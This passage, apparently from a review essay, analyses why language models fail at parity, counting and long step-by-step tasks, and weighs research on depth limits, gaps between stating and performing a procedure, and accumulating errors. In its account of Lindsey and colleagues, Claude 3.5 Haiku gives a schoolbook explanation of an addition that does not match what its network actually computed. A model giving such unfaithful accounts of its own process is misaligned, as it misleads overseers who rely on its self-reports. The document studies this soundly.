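Parity is also a finite automaton, with the two states "even" and "odd". In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run any finite automaton for n steps with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of n. For many automata, including parity's, a fixed number of layers is enough. They call a method a "shortcut" if it uses far fewer layers than steps, and such a method can be right on every input, unlike copying the first bit.

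The logarithm comes from combining steps in pairs. The first layer joins neighbouring steps into pairs, the second joins pairs into fours, and the third joins fours into eights. Seven layers cover 128 steps and ten cover 1,024. For parity, the layers would carry out the method of splitting the string into blocks and combining their parities, without writing out the steps. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce low-depth solutions for many kinds of automata, but these solutions were brittle and could fail on strings unlike those in training.

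Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined trained networks to find out which method they had learned. The networks received a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one. They couldn't read back their earlier answers, so they had to compute each answer using their layers alone. This task includes parity, because each rearrangement amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. If we write 0 for even and 1 for odd, the parity of the resulting bit string shows whether the final order is an even or an odd rearrangement of the original.

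| Method | How it works | Layers needed for 100 rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one rearrangement per layer | About 100 |
| Parallel | Uses a fixed-depth calculation, which exists for three objects | A fixed number |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring stretches, doubling their length at each layer | About 7 |
| Parity-associative | Finds the parity in a few layers and works out the rest by combining stretches | About 7 |

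Each method should leave its own pattern in the network's internal values. Li and colleagues looked for these patterns by fitting a linear readout at every layer and by copying values from one run into another. Some networks matched the associative method and others the parity-associative one, even when the networks differed only in the order of their training examples. They found no sign of the sequential or the fully parallel method. They acknowledge that a network using a method must have the matching pattern, but that having the pattern doesn't prove the network uses the method.

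Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. Those with the associative pattern generally did better on longer sequences. The parity-associative networks still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full order of the objects wrong.

Earlier training can determine which method a network learns. When Li and colleagues first trained networks to output only the parity, the networks went on to learn the parity-associative method. This happened even with pretrained Pythia models, small open language models that otherwise tended towards the associative method. When they took untrained networks and first trained them to predict the next item in artificial documents with recurring topics, the networks always learned the associative method. Training them first to predict random items made no difference, and model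 size mattered little.

The parity-associative networks learned parity over all 100 steps before they could reliably give the order of the objects, which seems to contradict the claim that parity is hard to learn. They probably managed this because training scored them after every rearrangement, so they could learn short sequences first and build on them. A network that is scored only once per string doesn't get this intermediate feedback. Proofs that parity becomes learnable with supervised intermediate steps support this explanation.

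These experiments weaken the first explanation in its simplest form. A network can carry out a valid decomposition inside a single forward pass, and whether it does so depends on its training. But Li and colleagues trained small networks on one task, and their results don't show that a general-purpose model uses the same method on a string of bits.

### Losing track of repeated tokens

Repetition causes a separate problem, because attention weights always add up to one. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the two final internal representations get closer and closer as the sequence grows, assuming that information about position fades with distance. Once the difference falls below the precision with which the computer stores numbers, the network has to give both sequences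 the same answer.

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers between one half and one are 1/256 apart. A single average in this format couldn't distinguish neighbouring counts in strings much longer than 256 bits. This limit isn't fixed, because a network can spread a count over many stored values. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Barbero and colleagues found that the difference between the representations of neighbouring counts was close to the limit of precision at about 50 repeated ones. The representations stayed distinct in longer strings when the digits were mixed, and in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept them distinct.

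Barbero and colleagues saw related errors in Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a single zero, the model began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. On counting tasks, its most frequent answer by far was 100. They suggest that the model was doing something like subitising, the way people judge a small number of objects at a glance, rather than counting. Answering 100 for any count near 100 shows low sensitivity, since adding or removing a one doesn't change the answer.

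The proof shows that the problem must eventually appear as strings get longer, but not at what length. Some later models count hundreds of identical letters, far beyond the point where Gemma's representations nearly merged. The collapse is therefore a good candidate for explaining errors on very long runs of one symbol, but a poor one for explaining errors on short strings.

### Counts that don't reach the answer

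A network can count and still give a wrong answer. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found that individual items carry information about their place in the count, which the researchers could extract and transfer to another context. Lower layers encoded small counts, and a fuller representation of number emerged layer by layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (2026), Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues argue that counting across layers becomes less precise for larger counts because the network has limited depth. Both findings are consistent with the first explanation.

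Other researchers think the failure happens after the model has counted. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. But a linear readout taken at the end of the word gave the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers. The last layers then favoured a default answer, which was "1" in Qwen2.5-3B, where the final layer raised its probability by about 30%.

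Some of that readout accuracy may come from clues other than a count. For example, a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length helps to predict the count. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), Acharya, Rimal and colleagues point out that Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks. In Acharya and colleagues' own dataset, word length alone predicted the count correctly 44% of the time, against 31% for always guessing the most common count. Readouts from only 2 of 16 models beat the best predictor that used only the word and the letter asked about.

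Acharya and colleagues then rebuilt the task to remove clues from word length, repeated letters and the choice of letter. With three worked examples in the prompt, readouts from 14 of the 16 models now beat the word-only predictor, by up to 26 percentage points. They also beat the models' own answers by roughly 10 to 15 points. This is evidence of a gap between what a network encodes and what it outputs, but the gap is much smaller than the figures of 80% and 33% suggest. Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret, because the readouts learned from hundreds of labelled examples while the models saw only three.

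Venkatesh (2026) studied five small models in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, and concludes that a feed-forward block near the end of each network overwrites a correctly encoded count. When the prompt listed the word "apple" ten times, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and the 3B version answered 14. A readout predicted the true count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards, but the late block pushed the answer towards the wrong number.

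The experiments support part of that conclusion. In a list of identical words the count is also the length of the list, so the readout might be picking up length. Venkatesh also found that, just before the block, the 1B model favoured 12 at every length from 8 to 15. When he switched the block off, the model didn't give the right answer at any of the six lengths he tried. The result for the 3B model is better evidence. Replacing the block's output with its average over lists of different words brought the answer to within one of the true count at all six lengths, and the answer was exactly right at three. So something close to the count was evidently available, and the block was obscuring it.

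*The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, also attributes the failure of single-digit counting to the readout, where the network turns its internal values into a choice of token. Acharya and colleagues cite a related finding by Garcia (2026) that the direction encoding the count is almost at right angles to the directions that select each digit. A count stored that way has little influence on which digit the network outputs.

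It is unclear how much this applies to bit strings. Llama-3.2-1B, which miscounted ten apples, answered correctly for ten 1s and ten 0s but gave 9 for ten 7s. Venkatesh tested the digits only at length ten, so the correct answers could come from a tendency to output 10.

Qwen2.5-3B counted ten apples correctly, but it still answered 10 when Venkatesh replaced the fifth apple with a banana. If each apple is written as 1 and the banana as 0, the input changes from 1111111111 to 1111011111, which reverses the parity but not the majority. The answer stayed the same even though the model's attention gave the banana two to four times the weight of an apple in 10 of the 36 layers. Hahn and Rofin's theory predicts this low sensitivity, although nobody has traced this particular error to the process they describe.

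### What written steps add

Written reasoning removes the fixed limit on the number of steps, because each new token adds another forward pass. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng and colleagues proved, under a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, that a transformer of fixed depth can't evaluate arithmetic expressions directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can evaluate them by writing out the steps.

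What a transformer can compute depends on how many intermediate steps it writes before answering. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds only slightly to what a transformer can do. If the number is proportional to the length itself, the transformer can run any finite automaton, and if it is polynomial in the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results rest on some technical assumptions about the network, and they show that suitable parameters exist, not that a trained model has them.

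They also matter less for parity than they might seem to. Tracking five shuffled objects probably requires more than a fixed number of layers, so writing out the steps makes the task possible at lengths where it otherwise wouldn't be. Counting, majority and parity already have exact fixed-depth solutions, so writing out the steps instead changes how hard the method is to learn. Each new running value depends only on the previous value and one further bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 however long the string is.

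If a model fails at parity because it has to compute the answer in a single forward pass, then it should succeed when it can write down the running parity after each bit. A sentence or two of reasoning shouldn't be enough for a long string, because the number of steps has to grow with the number of bits.

The evidence supports this explanation when each step is easy to look up. GPT-4o counted the letters in single words perfectly once it reasoned first, and reasoning helped 12 of the 13 models that Dai and Fan tested on swaps. The prediction fails for rows of identical letters, where reasoning left the median capacity in their main comparison unchanged. Barbero and colleagues had already told Gemini 1.5 to break its counting problems down, with and without worked examples, and its performance still fell rapidly as the sequences grew. They argue that written reasoning can't overcome the collapse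 of representations, because each new forward pass reads the same input and extra text doesn't separate two inputs that the network represents identically.

A defender of the first explanation can account for these failures by adding that writing out the steps helps only when a single forward pass can reliably do each one, including finding the next item.

But the condition doesn't cover every failure. Some models state a correct counting rule and have thousands of tokens left, yet answer without counting. Limited depth may explain why a model can't finish the task in one pass, but not why it leaves out steps it has room to write.

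## Second explanation: stating a procedure and performing it are separate abilities

The second explanation for a model that states a counting rule but doesn't count is that it learned to state the rule separately from learning to answer the question. It learned explanations from textbooks and tutorials and answers from other text, and nothing in training forced the two to agree. A model could then describe the running-value method for parity perfectly without the description affecting its answer for 11000.

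### The argument from 9.11 and 9.9

Zhang's case for this view begins with the two models that could explain how to compare decimals but judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Both gave strange reasons. GPT-4o brought up software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which is a reason to choose 9.9. It also gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the difference is −0.79. Zhang compares the models to patients who can describe an action they can't perform, and uses three premises to argue that explaining and executing rely on separate internal pathways.

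The first premise is that the network's representation of a number blends everything the number has meant in training text. LLaMA2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". In the model's input embeddings, "10" is closer to "1" than to "9". This may help explain the mistake about 9.11, but it doesn't prevent a network from handling numbers in an orderly way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and use it to add. A helix climbs steadily as it turns, so a position on it can encode both a number's rough size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the last digit.

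Zhang's next premise is that feed-forward blocks can't calculate exactly, so training fills them with stored answers. The proof is that a block computes a piecewise linear function, which can't match the curved product xy over an unbounded range. That is true of a single block multiplying numbers of any size, but written multiplication works on digits and is exact with a table of one hundred products and a rule for carrying. The proof also doesn't apply to comparing 9.11 and 9.9, which requires only the sign of their difference. Zhang also claims that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of majority gates can solve, but complexity theorists have long known that multiplying two whole numbers lies inside it.

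Trained networks are also evidence against this premise. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes small transformers that add and subtract numbers of 5 to 12 digits with more than 99.999% accuracy, even when a carry runs through every digit, as in 55555 + 44445. Zhang would probably reply, as Zhang's paper does to a similar result, that a network trained only on arithmetic never picks up the conflicting associations. But if the training data causes the failures, Zhang can no longer claim that the architecture makes exact calculation impossible.

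The last premise concerns stating and performing a procedure. Next-token prediction treats a description of multiplication and a finished multiplication as two pieces of text to continue, so Zhang argues that it never connects them. To test this, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation and a sentence containing the result. In the internal values of LLaMA2-7B-chat, the instructions formed their own cluster, while the equations and sentences lay closer together.

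This is weak evidence for separate pathways. "56 × 76 = 4256" already contains its answer, so the model had nothing to calculate. Instructions and equations also use different words, so a model would probably represent them differently even if it used the same internal steps to explain and to multiply. Another of Zhang's experiments is evidence against separate pathways. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from 10.5% to 100% when the prompt supplied the steps, so written instructions can guide its execution. The transcripts show that a model can explain a procedure correctly and still give a wrong answer, but the rest of the argument doesn't establish why.

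### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Two transcripts can't show how common the gap is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could recognise examples, produce new ones and edit a text to make it fit or not fit the concept.

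Their reasoning starts from how exams work. Let an interpretation f of a concept mark each possible example or statement as valid (1) or invalid (0), let f* be the correct interpretation, and let H be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which:

if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A short exam can test whether a person understands a concept because human misunderstandings are few and regular. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it passes such an exam, called the keystone, but its interpretation of the concept still differs from the correct one, f*. Mancoridis and colleagues counted a model as passing the keystone if it defined the concept correctly.

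The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often misused the concepts they had defined. The table gives raw error rates, whereas the paper doubles the rates for recognising examples and for self-disagreement so that a score of 1 corresponds to chance performance.

| Model | Errors in recognising examples | Errors in producing examples | Errors in editing | Disagreement with its own examples |
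|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The last column comes from a separate test of nine models. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a new query, judged whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did, although it misused concepts about as often as the others. The second explanation predicts that a model could give the right definition and still consistently accept its own wrong examples, a pattern that random slips would not produce. However, the two tests are only loosely comparable, because the self-disagreement test set no extra constraints on the examples and was probably easier.

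The framework doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstandings. A person who understands parity but miscounts one long string also has an interpretation that differs from f*. If H included such people, no short exam could be a keystone, since passing it wouldn't rule out a slip on some other question. The argument therefore depends on whether people who can define these concepts would make the same errors, which Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure. They offer examples of mistakes that they judge no such person would make. This is convincing for GPT-4o's failure to rhyme after explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme, but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to match experts' labels on posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting".

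Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct uses as well as the definition. Passing it only modestly improved a model's chances of answering ten further questions correctly. They take this as a sign that the problem isn't just that the test was too easy, but random slips could also explain it. A model that slipped at random on 28% of questions would get all ten right about 4% of the time, however many it had answered correctly before.

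The automated method used by Mancoridis and colleagues has the same weakness. A model writes new questions about a concept, answers them and grades the answers. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases, which they treat as a lower bound on misunderstanding. But slips in answering or grading would also raise that figure.

### Acting against a correct calculation

A model usually states a definition and uses it in response to separate prompts, so it may simply not recall the definition when it needs it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, do both in one response while playing a game. The game has several buttons, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to balance testing new buttons against pressing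 the best one found so far.

The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) does this by giving each button a value and pressing the button with the highest:

value = average reward + √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the current step number and N is the number of times the player has pressed the button. A rarely pressed button gets a large bonus, and an untried one has infinite value. At every step, the prompt included instructions to write down the algorithm, calculate the values and act on them.

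In one response, Gemma2 27B wrote out the algorithm and calculated 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. It also wrote that the other buttons were untried and had infinite value, but then gave green as the highest and pressed it.

Schmied and colleagues report that across 64 games, 87% of the model's written calculations identified the right button. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button 21% of the time and made a "greedy" choice, the best button it had already tried, 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices and its appendix gives 89% for correct calculations, but on any of these figures the model usually didn't press the button its calculation had identified.

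In every greedy error, the model passed over a button it had never pressed. A choice counts as greedy only if some other button has a higher value, and that button must be untried, because greedy already means the best of the tried ones. Random errors would have been spread across the buttons. This pattern also makes the 87% less impressive, since a correct calculation at those steps required little more than noticing that a button was untried. A model that avoids one button for forty steps adds forty errors to the total.

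The result therefore counts strongly against plain unreliability, but it doesn't show that the calculation and the action are disconnected. A strong tendency to repeat whatever has been rewarded may override the calculation. Gemma2 27B performed almost as well as UCB when the software made it try every button first. The parity task gives no rewards, so this tendency can't explain a wrong parity.

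Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own written reasoning. After training, both models earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. A bonus for pressing untried buttons during training raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. They conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured the gap directly only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which did not receive this training, so their results show that play improved without showing whether the models became better at acting on their own calculations.

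### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a more readable stand-in for the network, traced which internal features led to an output, and altered those features in the real model to check the result. For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When they replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento.

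Researchers found that the model used parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when someone asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

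That description gives a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it isn't what the network did. When asked "how did you do that?", the model continues the text with a likely explanation, and most explanations of addition in its training data describe carrying. Attention lets the model draw on internal values from earlier in the text, so an accurate report is possible in principle. But training a model to predict human-written explanations doesn't reward it for describing its own process, because the people who wrote them couldn't have known that process.

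If a model writes out the carrying steps before its answer, those steps might have been part of the calculation, but an explanation written after the answer can't have produced it. So a model that gives the right parity and then describes flipping a bit at every 1 may have used another method.

Lindsey and colleagues gained a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming that it is typical. The addition case supports only part of the second explanation, because the model had no trouble with either the sum or the method. It does show that a description can be unconnected to the process it is supposed to describe.

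### Separate abilities or plain unreliability

People also explain things that they do badly, but the familiar examples differ from comparing 9.11 with 9.9. A tennis coach may be physically unable to hit a serve he can describe, and people make mistakes in long division because it has many steps. Comparing two decimals is short and needs no physical ability. A better comparison would test people who have just explained how to compare decimals, and none of these researchers did this.

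A single wrong answer is compatible with almost any explanation. A model that compares decimals correctly nine times out of ten will eventually produce a transcript like Zhang's, even if it uses the same internal mechanisms to explain a procedure and to perform it. The errors in the button game are harder to dismiss because there were many and they tended in the same direction.

The order of the text could also have created the gap. In Claude Sonnet 4's correct teaching example, the steps came before the conclusion. If the model answered 9.11 first in the other conversation and then had to justify that answer, this would account for its giving a reason that supported the opposite one. In that case, a single forward pass produced the error, and the first explanation would cover it. This objection fails for Gemma2 27B, which wrote its calculation first and then contradicted it.

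The models in these tests are all old, and developers may have trained later ones on 9.11 and 9.9 because the example is so famous. A later model's success on that pair would therefore be weak evidence for or against either explanation. The newer models that Dai and Fan tested in 2026 still showed the broader mismatch. When these models gave a wrong answer, their reasoning nearly always contained a correct counting rule.

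Asking a model the same question repeatedly would help distinguish the second explanation from random error. Suppose a model states the parity method correctly and gets 80% of ten-bit strings right. If its errors are random and independent, asking about each string eleven times and taking the most common answer would raise its accuracy to about 99%. If it always fails on the same fifth of the strings, its accuracy would stay at 80%. Repeated errors on the same strings would rule out random error, but a shortcut inside the forward pass would also cause them.

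To show that the two abilities are separate, an experimenter would have to change one and measure the effect on the other. One way is to invent a procedure that appears nowhere in the training data, then fine-tune one copy of a model on descriptions of the procedure and another on inputs and answers. If the abilities are separate, the first copy should be able to state the procedure but not perform it, and the second should be able to perform it but not state it. If either kind of training improved both abilities, that would be evidence against the second explanation.

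Schmied and colleagues came close to running half of this experiment. They trained one model on UCB's button presses alone and another on the presses together with the written calculations, and both played about as well as UCB. So a model can learn to perform the procedure without being trained to write it out. They didn't report whether the first model could state the rule it was following. Gemma2 27B could already write out UCB before this training, so a clean test would need a rule that wasn't described in the model's earlier training data.

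## Third explanation: the steps are performed but small errors build up

According to the third explanation, the model follows the procedure it states, but each step has a small chance of error, so a mistake becomes more likely as the string gets longer. A model that gets 99 steps in 100 right will still make a mistake in most runs of 100 steps. On this account, the model can get the parity wrong even if it takes no shortcut and performs the method it describes.

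### How slips add up

Suppose the model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the other steps. The chance that all n steps are right is:

P(every step right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and 100 bits, this is 36.6%. The final parity is right more often than that, because one slip reverses the running value and a second slip reverses it back. Let qₙ be the chance that the running value is right after n bits. This happens if the value was right before and the model doesn't slip, or if it was wrong before and the model does:

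qₙ = (1 − e)qₙ₋₁ + e(1 − qₙ₋₁)

The running value starts out right, so q₀ = 1 and the solution is:

P(parity right) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

For the same 100 bits, the probability of a correct answer is 56.6%. In 20 runs out of 100, the model makes two or more errors that cancel, so more than a third of its correct answers come from a faulty list of steps. Someone who saw only the answers would think the model was doing little better than guessing.

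Most small errors don't change the majority answer, because a count that is off by one or two matters only near a tie. The table shows what happens on random 101-bit strings if a model misreads each bit with a fixed probability and makes no other errors.

| Chance of misreading a bit | Every step right | Exact count right | Parity right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
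| 1% | 36.2% | 46.2% | 56.5% | 94.6% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 86.0% |

Small errors in the steps could account for GPT-5.2's mistake on 11000. An error rate of 1% per bit would make about 5% of five-bit parities wrong, which is one or two of the 32 strings. But if the model had to answer at once, it wrote no steps, so the errors would have to occur in steps inside the forward pass.

If each step is more likely to be right than wrong, independent errors can lower parity accuracy towards 50% but never below it.

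### Testing execution on its own

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, which serves as the plan for that step, and only has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

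If step accuracy is a constant p and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step can run for 69 steps before its success rate falls to 50%, compared with 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely be noticeable on a short test, makes the run ten times longer.

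Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause that, far higher than the model's error rate at the start.

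The error rate therefore rose as the run went on. Mistakes carried forward in the total don't explain the rise, because Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the new total followed from the previous one, even if that one was wrong. To find the cause, they rewrote the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so conversation length wasn't the main problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a network trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

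Under self-conditioning, an early error makes later ones more likely, so accuracy falls faster than (1 − e)ⁿ would predict with e estimated from the first few steps.

When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. But the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an early slip makes later ones more likely within one long piece of reasoning, such as a written parity calculation. Telling models to check their previous total didn't solve the problem. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of space sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

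Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried could add no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Newer models have since replaced all three, but GPT-5 already made only about one error per 10,000 steps, assuming its errors were independent.

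GPT-5.2, a later model, lost count of identical letters at about 150 even with reasoning. A single slip rate for each model can't explain both results. The dictionary task may be easier because every item in it has a name.

### Errors that accumulate within the network

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that long runs fail because of noise in attention. At each step a model should attend to only a few tokens, but it also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors accumulate over the length of the text, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. With c as the length of the task, they derive:

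accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ(x) is the gamma function, the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to infinity, and γ(x, y) is the same integral stopped at y. The ratio gives the chance that the accumulated error stays below the threshold. The length c is squared because similar tokens tend to push the error in the same direction, so the error grows in proportion to c and its variance in proportion to c².

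When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with a constant slip rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Constant, independent slips | Accumulating noise (q = 2, r = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Noise can build up for some time without causing a mistake, so accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops quickly as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli report that their data poorly fit a model in which every step has the same, independent chance of error.

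Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning on. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, a dynamic programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, and addition in three forms (decimal, binary, and decimal with a prescribed algorithm). In the dynamic programming problem, the model had to choose numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers, and the prompt supplied complete pseudocode. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the prompt gave a rule for finding each move from the move's number in binary. Accuracy still collapsed on long problems, as it had in an earlier test that researchers at Apple interpreted as a breakdown of reasoning. Because the models had been given the algorithm, Raju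 and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to accumulated noise.

The formula fitted nearly all of the curves well, although it overestimated how well Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed short lists. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary decimal addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching between methods. To hold it to one method, they wrote a new prompt without the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, pair them and carry. The formula fitted the results from this prompt.

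That result suggests that the formula applies only when a model keeps to one procedure, as the third explanation assumes. The good fits elsewhere are less informative, because two adjustable parameters can match many smooth, falling curves. A version in which the variance grows with c instead of c² fitted equally well on average. The parameter q is also hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens. On the chain of linear formulas, q was 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both were choosing from the same numbers. On the prescribed addition, Pro's value was 0.56, about half a token. Because the score depended only on the final answer, a good fit can't show that the model performed every step.

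Two of their findings bear on strings of bits. All three models did worse at binary addition than at decimal, as we would expect if a model loses its place more easily among zeros and ones. Labels may help. When a prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash attach a power of x to each digit before multiplying, it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the steps of the multiplication, so the labels may not be the only reason for the better result. The equivalent for parity would be to number every bit.

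### Steps that go wrong every time

Taking the most common result of several attempts removes most independent errors. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps where this doesn't work. Their main test was Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a row of 2n + 1 cells must swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt included the winning strategy. Each move was a separate call to the model, which received only the current board and returned one move and the new board.

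GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, produced results that length alone can't explain:

| Checkers per side | Moves | One attempt per move | Vote on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model almost always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move puzzle. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time and kept giving the same wrong board. More votes make such an error more certain. Since each call saw only the current board, the model could not detect the mistake later in the run. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

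The errors came from miscounting identical checkers. GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker to a long block of blue ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini tended to drop one from a long block of red ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but did not try it.

Their method, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times. If the answers disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current board and the previous one. The program discards predictions that contradict moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. This works because the difficulty of a move can depend on where the model starts. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted its hardest move in the 15-checker puzzle in only half of its attempts when it started there, but in all of them when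 it started two moves earlier. For o4-mini on the 13-checker puzzle, LEAD raised the success rate from 0% to 76%, but it used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

In a parity calculation, a step that reliably fails on a given string would reverse the final answer almost every time. Accuracy on that string could then fall well below 50%, which small independent errors can't cause.

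### Where long runs break down

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem and found that accuracy collapsed suddenly on some of them. Most open models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. The puzzle's length explains part of this drop, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But a model with a constant error rate per move that solved 80% of five-disk puzzles (31 moves) would still solve about 64% with six disks and 40% with seven. So either the error rate rises with length or the models are failing in another way.

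Srivastava and colleagues found that on a 127-move Tower of Hanoi, ordinary models went wrong at move 23 and reasoning models at move 89. They attribute the later failures to trouble keeping track of the state of the puzzle. The reasoning models tried to correct themselves, but Srivastava and colleagues report that these attempts introduced errors at a rate of 87.6%. A typical breaking point can't by itself show whether slips are random. We would also need to know how the first errors were spread over many runs, because if the slip rate is constant, every move is equally likely to fail in the runs that reach it without an error.

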